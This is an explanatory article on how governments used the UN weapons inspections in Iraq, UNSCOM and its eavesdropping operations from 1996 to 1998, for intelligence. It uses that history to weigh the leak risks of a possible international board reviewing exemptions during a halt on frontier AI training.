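# How governments have used international inspection bodies for spying, from UNSCOM in Iraq to a possible AI training review board

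## Inspection bodies and the information they hold

An inspection body is an international organisation that checks on site whether a state is meeting an obligation, such as a duty to give up its chemical weapons. Its inspectors enter places that foreign intelligence services want to see, such as missile plants, barracks and government archives, and governments have at times used that access for their own purposes. The best-known case is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991. In January 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq's leadership. Iran has since accused inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of spying as well. An international panel that decided which projects could go ahead during a halt on advanced AI development would face the same difficulty, though no such panel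 exists yet.

### What the inspectors had to check, and for whom

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in the Gulf War. *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the ceasefire terms on 3 April, required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and the related factories and laboratories. UNSCOM, a special commission, would carry out on-site inspections at the locations Iraq declared and any others it chose. The resolution made the IAEA responsible for inspecting Iraq's nuclear programme, but UNSCOM could name extra sites for the nuclear inspectors too.

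The UN Secretary-General appointed UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, and 20 other commissioners from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. The Australian diplomat Richard Butler succeeded Ekéus in July 1997. The commissioners met only about twice a year. Governments lent UNSCOM most of the people who carried out the inspections. A seconded expert is a person whom a government lends to an international body and continues to employ or pay. According to the United Nations, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on the inspection teams by the end of 1999.

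UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, which in *Resolution 715* (1991) called it "a subsidiary organ of the Security Council". From 1996 its chairman had to give the Council a formal written report twice a year, and he and his experts briefed the Council several times in between. Some of the governments that supplied inspectors were also Council members, so they received these reports and briefings.

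Iraq had to grant these teams remarkable rights. They could:

- move anywhere in the country without notice and enter any site, above or below ground
- copy any relevant record, conduct interviews, and take photographs from the ground or the air
- install monitoring equipment and carry samples out of the country
- communicate freely by radio and satellite

The commission fielded more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998. Few intelligence services could have arranged anything like it for themselves.

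The IAEA, by contrast, is permanent and worldwide. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons must conclude safeguards agreements with the agency that let its inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency's Statute, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), sets out the chain of command. The Board of Governors, a committee of member states, appoints a Director General to head the staff, with the approval of the General Conference, where all members sit. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who under the Statute "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board".

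In December 1999, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which was to look for the same weapons and run a reinforced system of long-term monitoring. The Secretary-General chose its chairman, subject to the Council's approval. Holbrooke's *Letter dated 27 January 2000 from the President of the Security Council* (2000) gave that approval for the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. A college of 16 commissioners advised Blix, who had to consult them before reporting to the Council every three months. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002), its staff were employees of the United Nations, unlike UNSCOM's. The staff could not enter Iraq until November 2002, and they left in March 2003, shortly before the American invasion. The Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007.

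### Why proof of compliance gives other things away

An inspector who checks a hangar for banned missiles also learns how thick the roof is, where the guards stand and which road leads to the door. Access broad enough to prove compliance may therefore show an adversary what to attack, but restricting it enough to remove that danger may let the state hide a violation. This is the transparency–security trade-off, which political scientists have modeled formally.

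The roof, the guards and the road are collateral information, which is what an inspector learns beyond what the mandate requires. Inspectors learn it even when they act in good faith. UNSCOM's teams needed to know exactly where a suspect building stood, if only to return to it, and a bomber crew needs the same location to hit it.

### Three meanings of "spying"

People who accuse an inspection body of spying may have any of three quite different acts in mind.

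A government may use the body's staff or equipment to collect intelligence for itself. Suppose a technician on loan from that government installs a camera at a factory, as the mandate allows, but also hides an unauthorized radio receiver in the housing. The inspection then serves as cover for an intelligence operation that the head of the body may not know about. In 1999, newspapers reported that something similar had happened at UNSCOM.

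A government may also openly receive what the body has lawfully learned. For example, a defence ministry may ask a chemist it seconded to the body what she saw during three weeks in the field. The line between reporting and spying is hard to draw in such cases, because inspection bodies exist to inform governments. UNSCOM was designed to report to the Security Council. Problems arise when governments receive collateral information along with the findings, or when one government gets a fuller account than the others.

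Finally, a government may tap the body's communications or hack its computers from outside, as it might an embassy's. This requires no helper on the inspection team or seat on the governing board. The United Nations holds that espionage against it is illegal under several treaties, including the 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities. UNSCOM's agreement with Iraq relied on the same convention to protect UNSCOM's inspectors.

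The differences matter both for judging an accusation and for choosing defences. If an agency's confidential letter is found in a foreign intelligence file, an official may have passed it on or someone may have broken into the mail system, and the letter alone is not enough to tell which. Control over recruitment and equipment makes it harder to use an inspection as cover but does not secure a badly encrypted telephone line, and encryption does not stop an expert from disclosing information after returning home.

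Information also flows from governments to inspectors, and this is normal. Inspectors looking for things that a state has hidden need tips, and often ask for them. Resolution 687 cites "reports in the hands of Member States" that Iraq had tried to acquire material for nuclear weapons. In 1996 the Council approved a system for monitoring Iraq's imports. According to the United Nations, the system required any country that learned of an Iraqi attempt to buy banned items to report it. Governments also gave UNSCOM aircraft, equipment and expert staff worth about twice its cash spending of $25–30 million a year, or roughly $50–60 million a year.

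None of this is improper in itself. The usual safeguard is a rule that the body may take intelligence from governments but give none back. That rule is hard to keep when the government that supplies the aircraft also employs the people who interpret the photographs taken from it.

### A halt on AI training, and exceptions to it

A moratorium on frontier AI training would ban developers from training systems beyond a certain size, either for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Its scale is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

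The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a proposal for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit.

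To make the limits enforceable, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

Supporters of such a ban might still allow exceptions, partly because FLOP measures the size of a run and only loosely the danger of the result. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their thresholds cautiously. Cautious thresholds will also catch harmless projects, perhaps a large model for forecasting weather. Researchers who work on making powerful systems safe may also need to train some of them. Exceptions could also be a way to end a halt. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement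 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Somebody would have to decide when those conditions had been met, and might well decide it one project at a time.

One advantage of a flat ban, though, is that it generates no applications to steal. Once exceptions are possible, a developer or state must file an exemption request explaining what it wants to train and why, and a panel called a training review board would rule on it. UNSCOM's inspectors mostly looked at what Iraq already had, whereas a training review board would read about systems that do not exist yet. It might learn a good part of the applicant's capability roadmap, which is its plan of what to build, when, by what methods and with how much computing power.

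No international board for reviewing AI training exists. The closest proposal is probably the approval step for mid-sized training runs in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They list the leaking of sensitive information through verification among the proposal's drawbacks, but think it is worth accepting given what they expect from a race to superintelligence. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

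### How far the United States and China have gone

A board without both the United States and China would have little to review, and talks between the two on AI are at an early stage. Shortly before a summit in September 2026, officials held talks that Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* as the first AI dialogue between the two countries. At the summit, the countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using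 the channel.

At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had just tightened its limits on chip exports to China. On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

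The US and Chinese governments have announced nothing that limits the training of AI systems or lets inspectors into a data centre. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's position makes an international board look unlikely for now.

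## How UNSCOM came to depend on national intelligence services

UNSCOM began work in 1991 with no intelligence service of its own, and its first chairman, Rolf Ekéus, did not expect to need one. He thought the job would take about six months. The ceasefire terms let Iraq export oil again once it gave up its banned weapons, and he assumed that a country losing some $30 million a day would hurry to comply. He therefore recruited arms-control specialists who could compare Iraq's list of weapons with the weapons themselves, as he explained in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's interviews, *Rolf Ekeus* (1998). Finding weapons that a government has hidden requires different skills.

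### What Iraq left off the list

Iraq's first nuclear declaration listed nothing, not even the reactor and enriched uranium that Iraq had admitted to before the war. Two weeks after the inspectors objected, Iraq declared exactly those items. David Kay, an American who led nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991 and 1992, gave this account in an interview for *Spying on Saddam*, a documentary by the American television series Frontline.

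The IAEA was poorly placed to check Iraq's declarations. Its inspectors had visited Iraq twice a year for ten years to look at three sites within 300 yards of one another, and had never asked to see the 200 or more buildings around them. Ekéus later estimated that Iraq had declared about a quarter of its missile programme, at most three-quarters of its chemical weapons, and none of its biological or nuclear weapons work.

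The inspectors soon had reason to doubt what they were told. When Ekéus visited Iraq's main chemical weapons plant in May 1991, he found the remains of papers that someone had burned just before his team arrived. In June, satellite observations led Kay's team to a military base. For a week Kay had given Iraq a day's notice of each inspection, and the material kept disappearing, so this time he arrived unannounced. The commander refused to open the gate but let some of the team climb a water tower just inside it. From there they saw a convoy of lorries leaving by the back, carrying calutrons, huge magnets used to enrich uranium. Inspectors chased the convoy and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

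The satellite analysts had directed the team to the right base, but they had also wrongly told Kay that it had no rear entrance. The team could use intelligence to decide where to look, but someone still had to climb the tower to see what was there.

### What governments supplied

One of Ekéus's first acts as chairman was to write to governments that had advanced weapons expertise, bordered Iraq or had old ties with it, asking what they knew about its banned programmes. Only the United States answered the first round. More governments contributed later, as they came to trust UNSCOM with secrets. Ekéus told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that much of the early material was slanted. He said governments sent him finished summaries instead of raw data, and often chose them to steer the inspectors in a particular direction.

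UNSCOM had few sources of intelligence other than national governments, which owned the satellites and the means of intercepting signals. Defectors also went to governments rather than to the United Nations, as Kay told Frontline. Those governments then decided what to pass on.

The most valuable contribution was probably the U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance plane. UNSCOM leased one with an American pilot, who flew from Saudi Arabia once or twice a week, formally under UNSCOM's command. Ekéus's office told Iraq two days ahead where the plane would cross the border and gave a 14-hour window, but did not reveal the route inside the country. His analysts looked for oddities such as a new ventilation system on a factory roof or a double fence around a remote building, and could then send a helicopter for a closer look. Germany supplied the first helicopters and Chile the later ones.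 About nine in ten of the oddities had an innocent explanation.

UNSCOM also relied for money on the governments that were already supplying its pictures and experts. Ekéus wanted the regular UN budget to pay for the inspections, but the United States blocked this, so he had to ask governments for contributions. At one point he signed staff to six-month contracts when he had only enough money for two months. The United States eventually released about $60 million to UNSCOM from frozen Iraqi assets. Ekéus came to like being funded outside the regular budget, because it kept the UN bureaucracy from telling him whom to hire.

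### Experts on loan

Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman from 1995, got his job when a friend at the British Foreign Office called to say that UNSCOM wanted someone and that the Foreign Office would pay. He explained in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Ewen Buchanan* (2001) that governments normally paid the professional staff they sent to UNSCOM. The UN payroll covered only support staff such as secretaries, accountants and travel clerks. An inspector from the British army stayed on army pay in Iraq and received roughly $100 a day from the UN for living costs.

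Ekéus tried to recruit widely, but few countries had the experts he needed. Only the five recognised nuclear powers had people who understood nuclear weapon design. Experts on long-range missiles came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany, and six or seven countries provided almost all the biologists. These countries also had large intelligence services and strong views about Iraq.

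China would not lend its missile experts, and Ekéus thought he understood why. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that specialists who work together every day may guard their national secrets for a month or two, but then start comparing notes about how things are done at home. On that view, a government that lends an expert risks giving away its own secrets as well as learning other countries' secrets.

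### What came back to the suppliers

UNSCOM combined tips from many governments with its own findings on the ground. Ekéus judged that this gave it more knowledge of Iraq's weapons than any single intelligence agency had. That knowledge made UNSCOM a valuable source of intelligence.

The United States was best placed to benefit. It operated the U-2, so it also had the photographs. Ekéus's first deputy, Robert Gallucci, left to run political and military affairs at the State Department, and the two stayed in touch. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador to the UN in 1991, used to go up to Ekéus's office during breaks in Security Council meetings to hear the latest. When other Council members asked why Pickering was so well informed, Ekéus replied that Pickering came and asked, and that he could not be expected to go to everyone else himself.

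Members of the US Congress wanted UNSCOM to publish the names of the foreign companies that had equipped Iraq's weapons programmes. Ekéus refused, and shared such names only with the government of the country concerned, because governments would stop talking to him if their firms faced American penalties. But he also gave governments information when he thought they had a good reason to ask, for instance if it would enable them to help the inspectors. Ekéus therefore decided case by case what to share with governments, rather than following a strict rule that information should only flow from them to UNSCOM.

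Britain gave UNSCOM extensive support. *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt, 2001) lists experts, equipment and policy staff at UNSCOM's New York headquarters. Paul Hatt himself served as an UNSCOM commissioner for about three years while holding a desk job in the British defence ministry.

Britain's Ministry of Defence called its part in the inspections Operation Rockingham. From 1991, a small cell in the Defence Intelligence Staff, the ministry's intelligence arm, briefed British experts before they left for inspections, passed intelligence to UNSCOM and handled the information that came back. This gave British intelligence a regular channel to people inside the inspections. Briefing a country's own experts is not spying, and the operation was not secret, since the ministry had mentioned it in published papers. In 2003 Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector and US Marine intelligence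 officer, alleged that the cell picked out evidence that made Iraq look guilty and ignored the rest, but the allegation rests largely on his word.

UNSCOM also had practical reasons to talk to Israel. Iraq had bought 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and to account for them all, Ekéus's staff had to ask the Israelis how many had hit their country in 1991. Closer cooperation began in 1994, according to Barton Gellman's reporting in the Washington Post in September 1998. Israeli military intelligence passed on information about Iraq's purchases and hiding methods, and UNSCOM staff took U-2 film to Israel, where Israeli specialists helped to interpret it. In return, Israel saw recent aerial photographs of an enemy that had fired missiles at its cities. The arrangement is hard to classify, partly because the inspectors were seeking help with their mandate but were also helping a hostile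 neighbour learn about Iraq.

### The captured nuclear documents

The sharpest early dispute over who saw UNSCOM's findings first concerns a raid in September 1991. A defector had reported that Iraq was collecting its nuclear papers in one building in Baghdad. The building was near Kay's hotel, and on a visit in July Kay had jogged around it to see how it was guarded. Ekéus and Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, hesitated to send a team into the middle of the capital, but Ekéus gave the order.

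The team found papers describing Iraq's progress towards a nuclear weapon, including design drawings. Iraqi officials threw the inspectors out of the building and took some of the documents by force, and later returned only part of them. The inspectors refused to leave the car park without the rest and stayed there for four days. At Ekéus's request, they used a portable satellite telephone to give interviews to broadcasters around the world.

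Critics of the inspections have claimed that the team also sent the contents of the documents to Washington before the UN or the IAEA had them, which would mean it bypassed the two organisations it was working for. In his interview with Frontline, Kay describes the raid and the telephone at length but neither confirms nor denies the claim. His account shows that the team had the means and plenty of time to do it. The claim is therefore plausible, but it remains unproved without a transmission record or testimony from someone who sent or received the papers.

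The inspectors' motive would also matter. If they expected to lose the documents at any moment, they had good reason to get the contents out by the quickest route, and doing so would differ from a standing arrangement to serve Washington first.

### Whom the experts worked for

Each inspector signed a pledge to report only to the chairman and to take no instructions from any government. Inspectors needed the chairman's permission to give data to officials at home, although Ekéus tolerated what he called "war stories" about how a team had operated.

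He had two further protections. First, he initially chose people he knew, or people they recommended, and did not invite back anyone he was unhappy with. This protection weakened as the operation grew. Second, he limited who knew the target before an inspection to the chairman, the mission planner, the team leader and a few others. Ordinary team members learned it when they reached the door.

Keeping targets secret helped to stop anyone from warning Iraq, but an inspector could still tell his own government afterwards what he had seen. Ekéus told the Yale-UN Oral History Project in 1998 that a government might plant an agent on a team, though he thought agents were easy to spot because nobody can pass as a chemical weapons expert without a career in science. This is a good way to detect impostors, but it would not catch a real chemist who reported to the defence laboratory that had lent him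 to UNSCOM.

In 1998 Ekéus did not regard such leaks as serious spying, but in 2002 he told Swedish radio that the United States and other powers had pressed for information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

Hatt is more candid about ordinary practice. He writes that an inspection body must expect the intelligence analysts it recruits to stay in touch with their old agencies, at least informally. He sees an advantage in these links because they can bring in new information. He recommends that the body pay its own staff, so that they know whom they work for, and that its leaders still take national loyalties into account. UNSCOM had two months' money in the bank, so it could hardly have taken over the salaries of its professional staff.

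Hatt is describing a general tendency, and neither he nor Ekéus names an inspector who broke the undertaking. The evidence varies by country. Ekéus mentioned Russia and the United States as examples of large countries that might try to extract information from UNSCOM, but added that he was not accusing either. France had the opportunity, since it lent experts in fields where few countries had any and supplied protective suits and gas masks, but this does not show that French inspectors reported to Paris.

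Ekéus had direct evidence that someone on or around the Security Council was leaking to Iraq. During a stand-off in 1992, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told him that Iraq knew every word spoken in the Council's closed sessions, and correctly described an American move to soften a warning to Iraq. Ekéus never learned who it was, though he suspected an Arab member of the Council.

### The case for using intelligence

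In Resolution 699 of June 1991, the Security Council encouraged all member states to give UNSCOM the fullest help they could, in cash and in kind. UNSCOM's defenders can point out that a government that lent it an expert or gave it a satellite photograph was doing what the Council had asked.

They can also point to the calutrons and the nuclear documents, two of the most important finds of 1991, which both began with outside information. Kay told Frontline that he doubted he would have found anything without satellite photography and other intelligence. He argues more broadly that Iraq created the need for this help, because inspectors could have counted and destroyed its weapons without spies if it had declared them honestly.

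Intelligence was not enough by itself, and sometimes other things mattered more. Defectors were often very bad at reading maps. Inspections without notice, which Kay considered one of the great advances of the period, required a change of policy but no secret information. At Al-Hakam, a remote plant that Iraq said made chicken feed, inspectors noticed that the building plans Iraq had supplied were missing the section on ventilation. Ekéus concluded that Al-Hakam was a biological weapons plant, since such plants need special ventilation to keep germs from escaping. In 1996 a team dug into a bombed bunker and broke open a safe containing reports on VX, a nerve agent. Iraq had admitted making 25 grams, but according to Ekéus, the reports proved that it had made 4,000 kilograms.

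The two men disagree about how much credit the inspectors deserve for uncovering the biological programme. Ekéus says that UNSCOM's experts identified it in 1994 and 1995. Kay says that it came to light only when two of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law defected in August 1995. One of them, Hussein Kamel, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. After he left, Iraq led the inspectors to a large store of documents. Both accounts may be partly right, because the inspectors could have suspected the programme before the defections and learned its full extent only afterwards.

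Hatt also calls intelligence vital. He expects an inspection body to rely heavily on governments at first and later develop its own sources. He adds that the body may, if necessary, supply intelligence to other organisations. This is a striking position for a former commissioner, because it amounts to giving up the one-way rule.

Kay called the relationship a "Faustian bargain". In his view, the intelligence agencies gave UNSCOM far more than they took between 1991 and 1993, but the balance began to shift in 1994 and 1995, before UNSCOM started intercepting Iraqi communications. Governments were concluding that the only way to end Iraq's weapons programmes was to remove Saddam Hussein. For the United States that could mean another war, and its agencies came under pressure to collect everything they could about Iraq, where they had almost no access except through UN inspection teams.

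Kay had stopped inspecting by then, so his dates are a well-informed outsider's estimate. He rejected Ritter's charge that the CIA had infiltrated and undermined UNSCOM as "way over the top." His own explanation was that the agencies had their own work to do in Iraq, and the longer they cooperated with UNSCOM, the more reason they had to use its access for that work.

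## The eavesdropping operations in Iraq, 1996 to 1998

Between 1996 and 1998, three separate operations used UNSCOM's presence in Iraq to intercept Iraqi communications. They differed in who knew about them and who kept the recordings. UNSCOM's chairman approved the first, and the United States ran the second. UNSCOM's leaders say they knew nothing about the third. The three are easy to confuse because newspapers disclosed them all within two months in early 1999.

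### Scanners in backpacks

By 1995 the inspectors had good photographs and plenty of tips, but Iraq kept emptying buildings before they arrived. Scott Ritter, who led UNSCOM's investigation of this concealment, wanted to listen to the people giving the orders. On a trip to Israel that year, he asked Israeli intelligence for recorders and commercial scanners that could pick up any radio frequency. Ekéus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions" in 1996. This account comes from a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, who relied mainly on unnamed US and UN officials. Klevnas later circulated the article to a campaign group's mailing list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

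Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks, according to Time. They first worked out which frequencies the Iraqi security units used, then recorded the traffic. Much of it was in code that UNSCOM could not break, so the recordings were carried by hand to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States.

As Ritter had hoped, some of the messages were warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming, and orders to hide things. But the decoded versions came back too late to catch anyone. Lippman and Gellman report that the inspectors never had the intercepts in real time, and that the intercepts were valuable because they showed how Iraq organised its concealment. Time's sources said that British analysts grew tired of listening to thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless.

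Press accounts differ on some details. In the Boston Globe article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, Lynch (1999) dates the start to February 1996 and says the United States supplied the scanners, whereas the Post and Time trace them to Israel. His sources also described inspectors at UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters listening in on mobile phones and walkie-talkies. This may be compatible with the Post's account if the inspectors could follow uncoded conversations live but had to wait for the coded ones.

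Everyone who has spoken on the record about this operation agrees that it belonged to UNSCOM. Ekéus told Lynch that UN inspectors ran and controlled it. Ritter, asked whether the United States had been in charge, answered "Hell, no." In an interview with Frontline, he argued that techniques usually associated with espionage were lawful inspection work as long as the people using them answered only to the chairman.

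### The same guards, the same frequencies

The scanners inevitably picked up communications about Saddam Hussein's security as well as weapons secrets. Hussein Kamel, who defected in 1995, told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organisation were hiding Iraq's banned material. Both also protected Saddam and his palaces. According to Lippman and Gellman, the people hiding the material used the same encrypted radio frequencies as the people protecting Saddam.

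An Iraqi officer might radio an order to move a lorry full of documents, then use the same channel ten minutes later to arrange the president's route across Baghdad. A scanner tuned to that channel would record both conversations. Someone would have to decode and listen to them to tell them apart, and would then know where the president was going. The two kinds of traffic overlapped because of how Iraq had organised its security, and UNSCOM could have avoided intercepting both only by not listening at all.

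Ekéus told Lippman and Gellman that in early 1997 he had warned members of the Security Council that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein. His account is evidence that he did not conceal this side effect from the Council, but it does not show that he told its members about the scanners.

UNSCOM still had to decide what to do with the material it should not have had. "We knew a hell of a lot of information about presidential security," Ritter told Lynch, but he said that if his team found anything bearing on Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it." He could speak only for his own team, and analysts working for three governments had decoded the recordings and would have heard the same conversations before his team read the transcripts. Israel had an obvious reason to retain any information about Saddam's security.

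*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials later described what Washington learned as a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. One senior intelligence official asked *Time* whether the agencies were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears". The byproduct argument explains why the information reached American analysts, but not why they should have been free to keep it and use it for other purposes.

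### The American takeover of March 1998

In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with its own automated equipment. American officials cited safety. Ekéus and his successor, Richard Butler, had worried that Iraqis might kill an inspector caught with a hidden recorder. Ritter said instead that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw from the operation so that it alone would control the intelligence. The two explanations are compatible, since carrying the scanners was dangerous and replacing them also removed UNSCOM's other partners from the operation.

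The new system worked like this:

1. Agents of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and planted devices disguised as ordinary objects, according to Time.
2. The devices followed the Iraqi frequencies that interested the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. They skipped the others.
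3. They relayed the signals to a satellite link in a nearby country, which sent them on to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland.
4. The NSA decoded and translated the messages, and returned a selection to UNSCOM.

Reporters disagreed about who had planted the equipment. Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, noted that the New York Times described a single CIA spy setting up one device, while Time described several Defense Intelligence Agency operatives planting bugs around the city. Vest and Madsen themselves suspected the Special Collection Service, which the CIA and the NSA ran jointly. There was less disagreement about where the data went. According to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*, the Wall Street Journal also reported that the intercepts went by satellite to the NSA, which passed some of them back.

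What Butler agreed to is less clear. The Clinton administration said it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Ritter told Lynch that the United States took control in April with Butler's approval. Butler said it was "completely false" that he had handed the Americans such a function to run inside UNSCOM. But he told Frontline that he had approved gifts of people and technology to help UNSCOM get past Iraq's deceptions. He probably accepted the American equipment but disputes that this meant giving up control.

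Washington ruled that only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the intercepted material. A slightly larger group, a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders, had full access to the system itself, according to Weiner (1999) in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*. Those four countries and Canada already shared signals intelligence under a secret treaty. Gordon Oehler, who had directed the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, told Weiner that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians "would kill it". His concern was reasonable, since Russia and France were eager to resume business with Baghdad, but excluding the three countries meant that three permanent members of the Security Council could not see what one of the Council's own bodies was collecting.

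Ritter, who had started the eavesdropping, lost his access. According to Lippman and Gellman, the US government excluded him partly because he had married a Russian. The Justice Department was also investigating allegations that he had improperly given classified information to Israel, and officials feared the case would help Iraqi propaganda. Ritter told Frontline that both Butler and the US government had approved everything he did with Israel.

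Vest and Madsen report Ritter's claim that the United States wanted a foreigner with an American security clearance to run the equipment. At Washington's prompting, Ritter asked Australia for a specialist, who arrived in Baghdad in July 1998. In early August the Australian took Ritter aside and said the system was collecting a great deal of data, but nobody was telling him whether any of it was useful. He said that, in his experience, this was a massive intelligence operation that went beyond UNSCOM's job. We have only Ritter's account of this warning, but it came from a professional who had no obvious reason to complain.

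Ritter also said that Britain withdrew its staff because the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. A British intelligence officer told Vest and Madsen that another reason was lingering resentment that the NSA had broken a UN code used by British and French peacekeepers in Bosnia.

### Losing the recordings

UNSCOM had always needed help decoding Iraqi messages, but until 1998 its own inspectors recorded them and more than one country decoded them. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, returned complete transcripts. If the British tired of the work or the Israelis seemed to be holding something back, UNSCOM could take a tape to another country.

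After March 1998 the NSA alone decided which frequencies to record, which messages to decode and which passages UNSCOM would see. It sent UNSCOM "tear line" transcripts, which are secret reports shortened so that an agency can give them to outsiders. Some UNSCOM officials believed that the NSA also delayed the transcripts to hide how thoroughly it had penetrated Iraq's communications.

American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. This may have been true, but as Lippman and Gellman observed, UNSCOM could not check it. At one point UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw material. Such a visit offers limited reassurance, because the hosts choose what the visitors see.

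Even an honest NSA analyst might have left out something important, because relevance depends on what the reader already knows. An analyst in Maryland might discard a dull conversation about a lorry and a farm, but an inspector who has spent months looking for a particular set of documents might recognise a clue in it.

UNSCOM had gained the ability to check what the Americans told it about the photographs from the U-2 aircraft, an ability it lost with the radio intercepts in 1998. At first American specialists examined the film and gave UNSCOM prints and written reports, as Ritter recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998). UNSCOM later brought in photo interpreters from other countries and asked for the rolls of film. The Americans agreed, and UNSCOM stored the film in New York and did its own analysis. It could then take the film to Israel when the American reports did not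 answer its questions. Washington could still use the same images.

UNSCOM's loss of control over the raw data was the turning point, more so than the decision to eavesdrop. In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM ran an intelligence operation with help from governments that could also benefit from it. By 1998, the United States was running the eavesdropping under UNSCOM's cover and passing it only some of the intelligence.

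In 2000, the Yale-UN Oral History Project asked Ekéus whether UNSCOM had lost some of its independence after he left. "Later on, maybe," he said. He noted that others had accused Butler of taking too much American advice, but he declined to judge. Ritter told Frontline more bluntly that Ekéus had been skeptical of everything the Americans did, while Butler believed what they told him. Ritter had fallen out with Butler by then, and the operation Butler inherited already depended on foreign decoders.

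### Antennas in the camera system

The third operation involved the video system UNSCOM used to monitor some Iraqi factories, and was separate from Ritter's scanners. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) describes a remote monitoring system with 30 cameras, which the UN began installing in 1995. In 1996 technicians added equipment that sent the pictures to UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad, so inspectors no longer had to visit each site to see the footage.

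On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained this equipment were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in it that intercepted microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post also reported that the targets included infantry and armoured forces, and that at least two other technicians, lent by the US government to run the cameras, worked for the CIA. The eavesdropping lasted three years.

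Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, identifies two differences between this operation and the radio operation that Washington had already confirmed. UNSCOM did not know about this one, and its purpose was unrelated to finding banned weapons. The byproduct argument therefore cannot excuse it. An army's ordinary traffic might occasionally mention a hidden missile, but such a message would not have helped the inspectors because UNSCOM received nothing from the antennas.

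The evidence for this operation is weaker than for the other two. The Post cited documents and unnamed "knowledgeable U.S. officials". The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. David Leavy, a White House spokesman, said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been unaware of the operation. According to an article that Hamre circulated on the same mailing list as Klevnas, the Post also noted that spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denials. These refusals suggest that the story may be true, but governments also refuse to discuss intelligence stories that are wrong.

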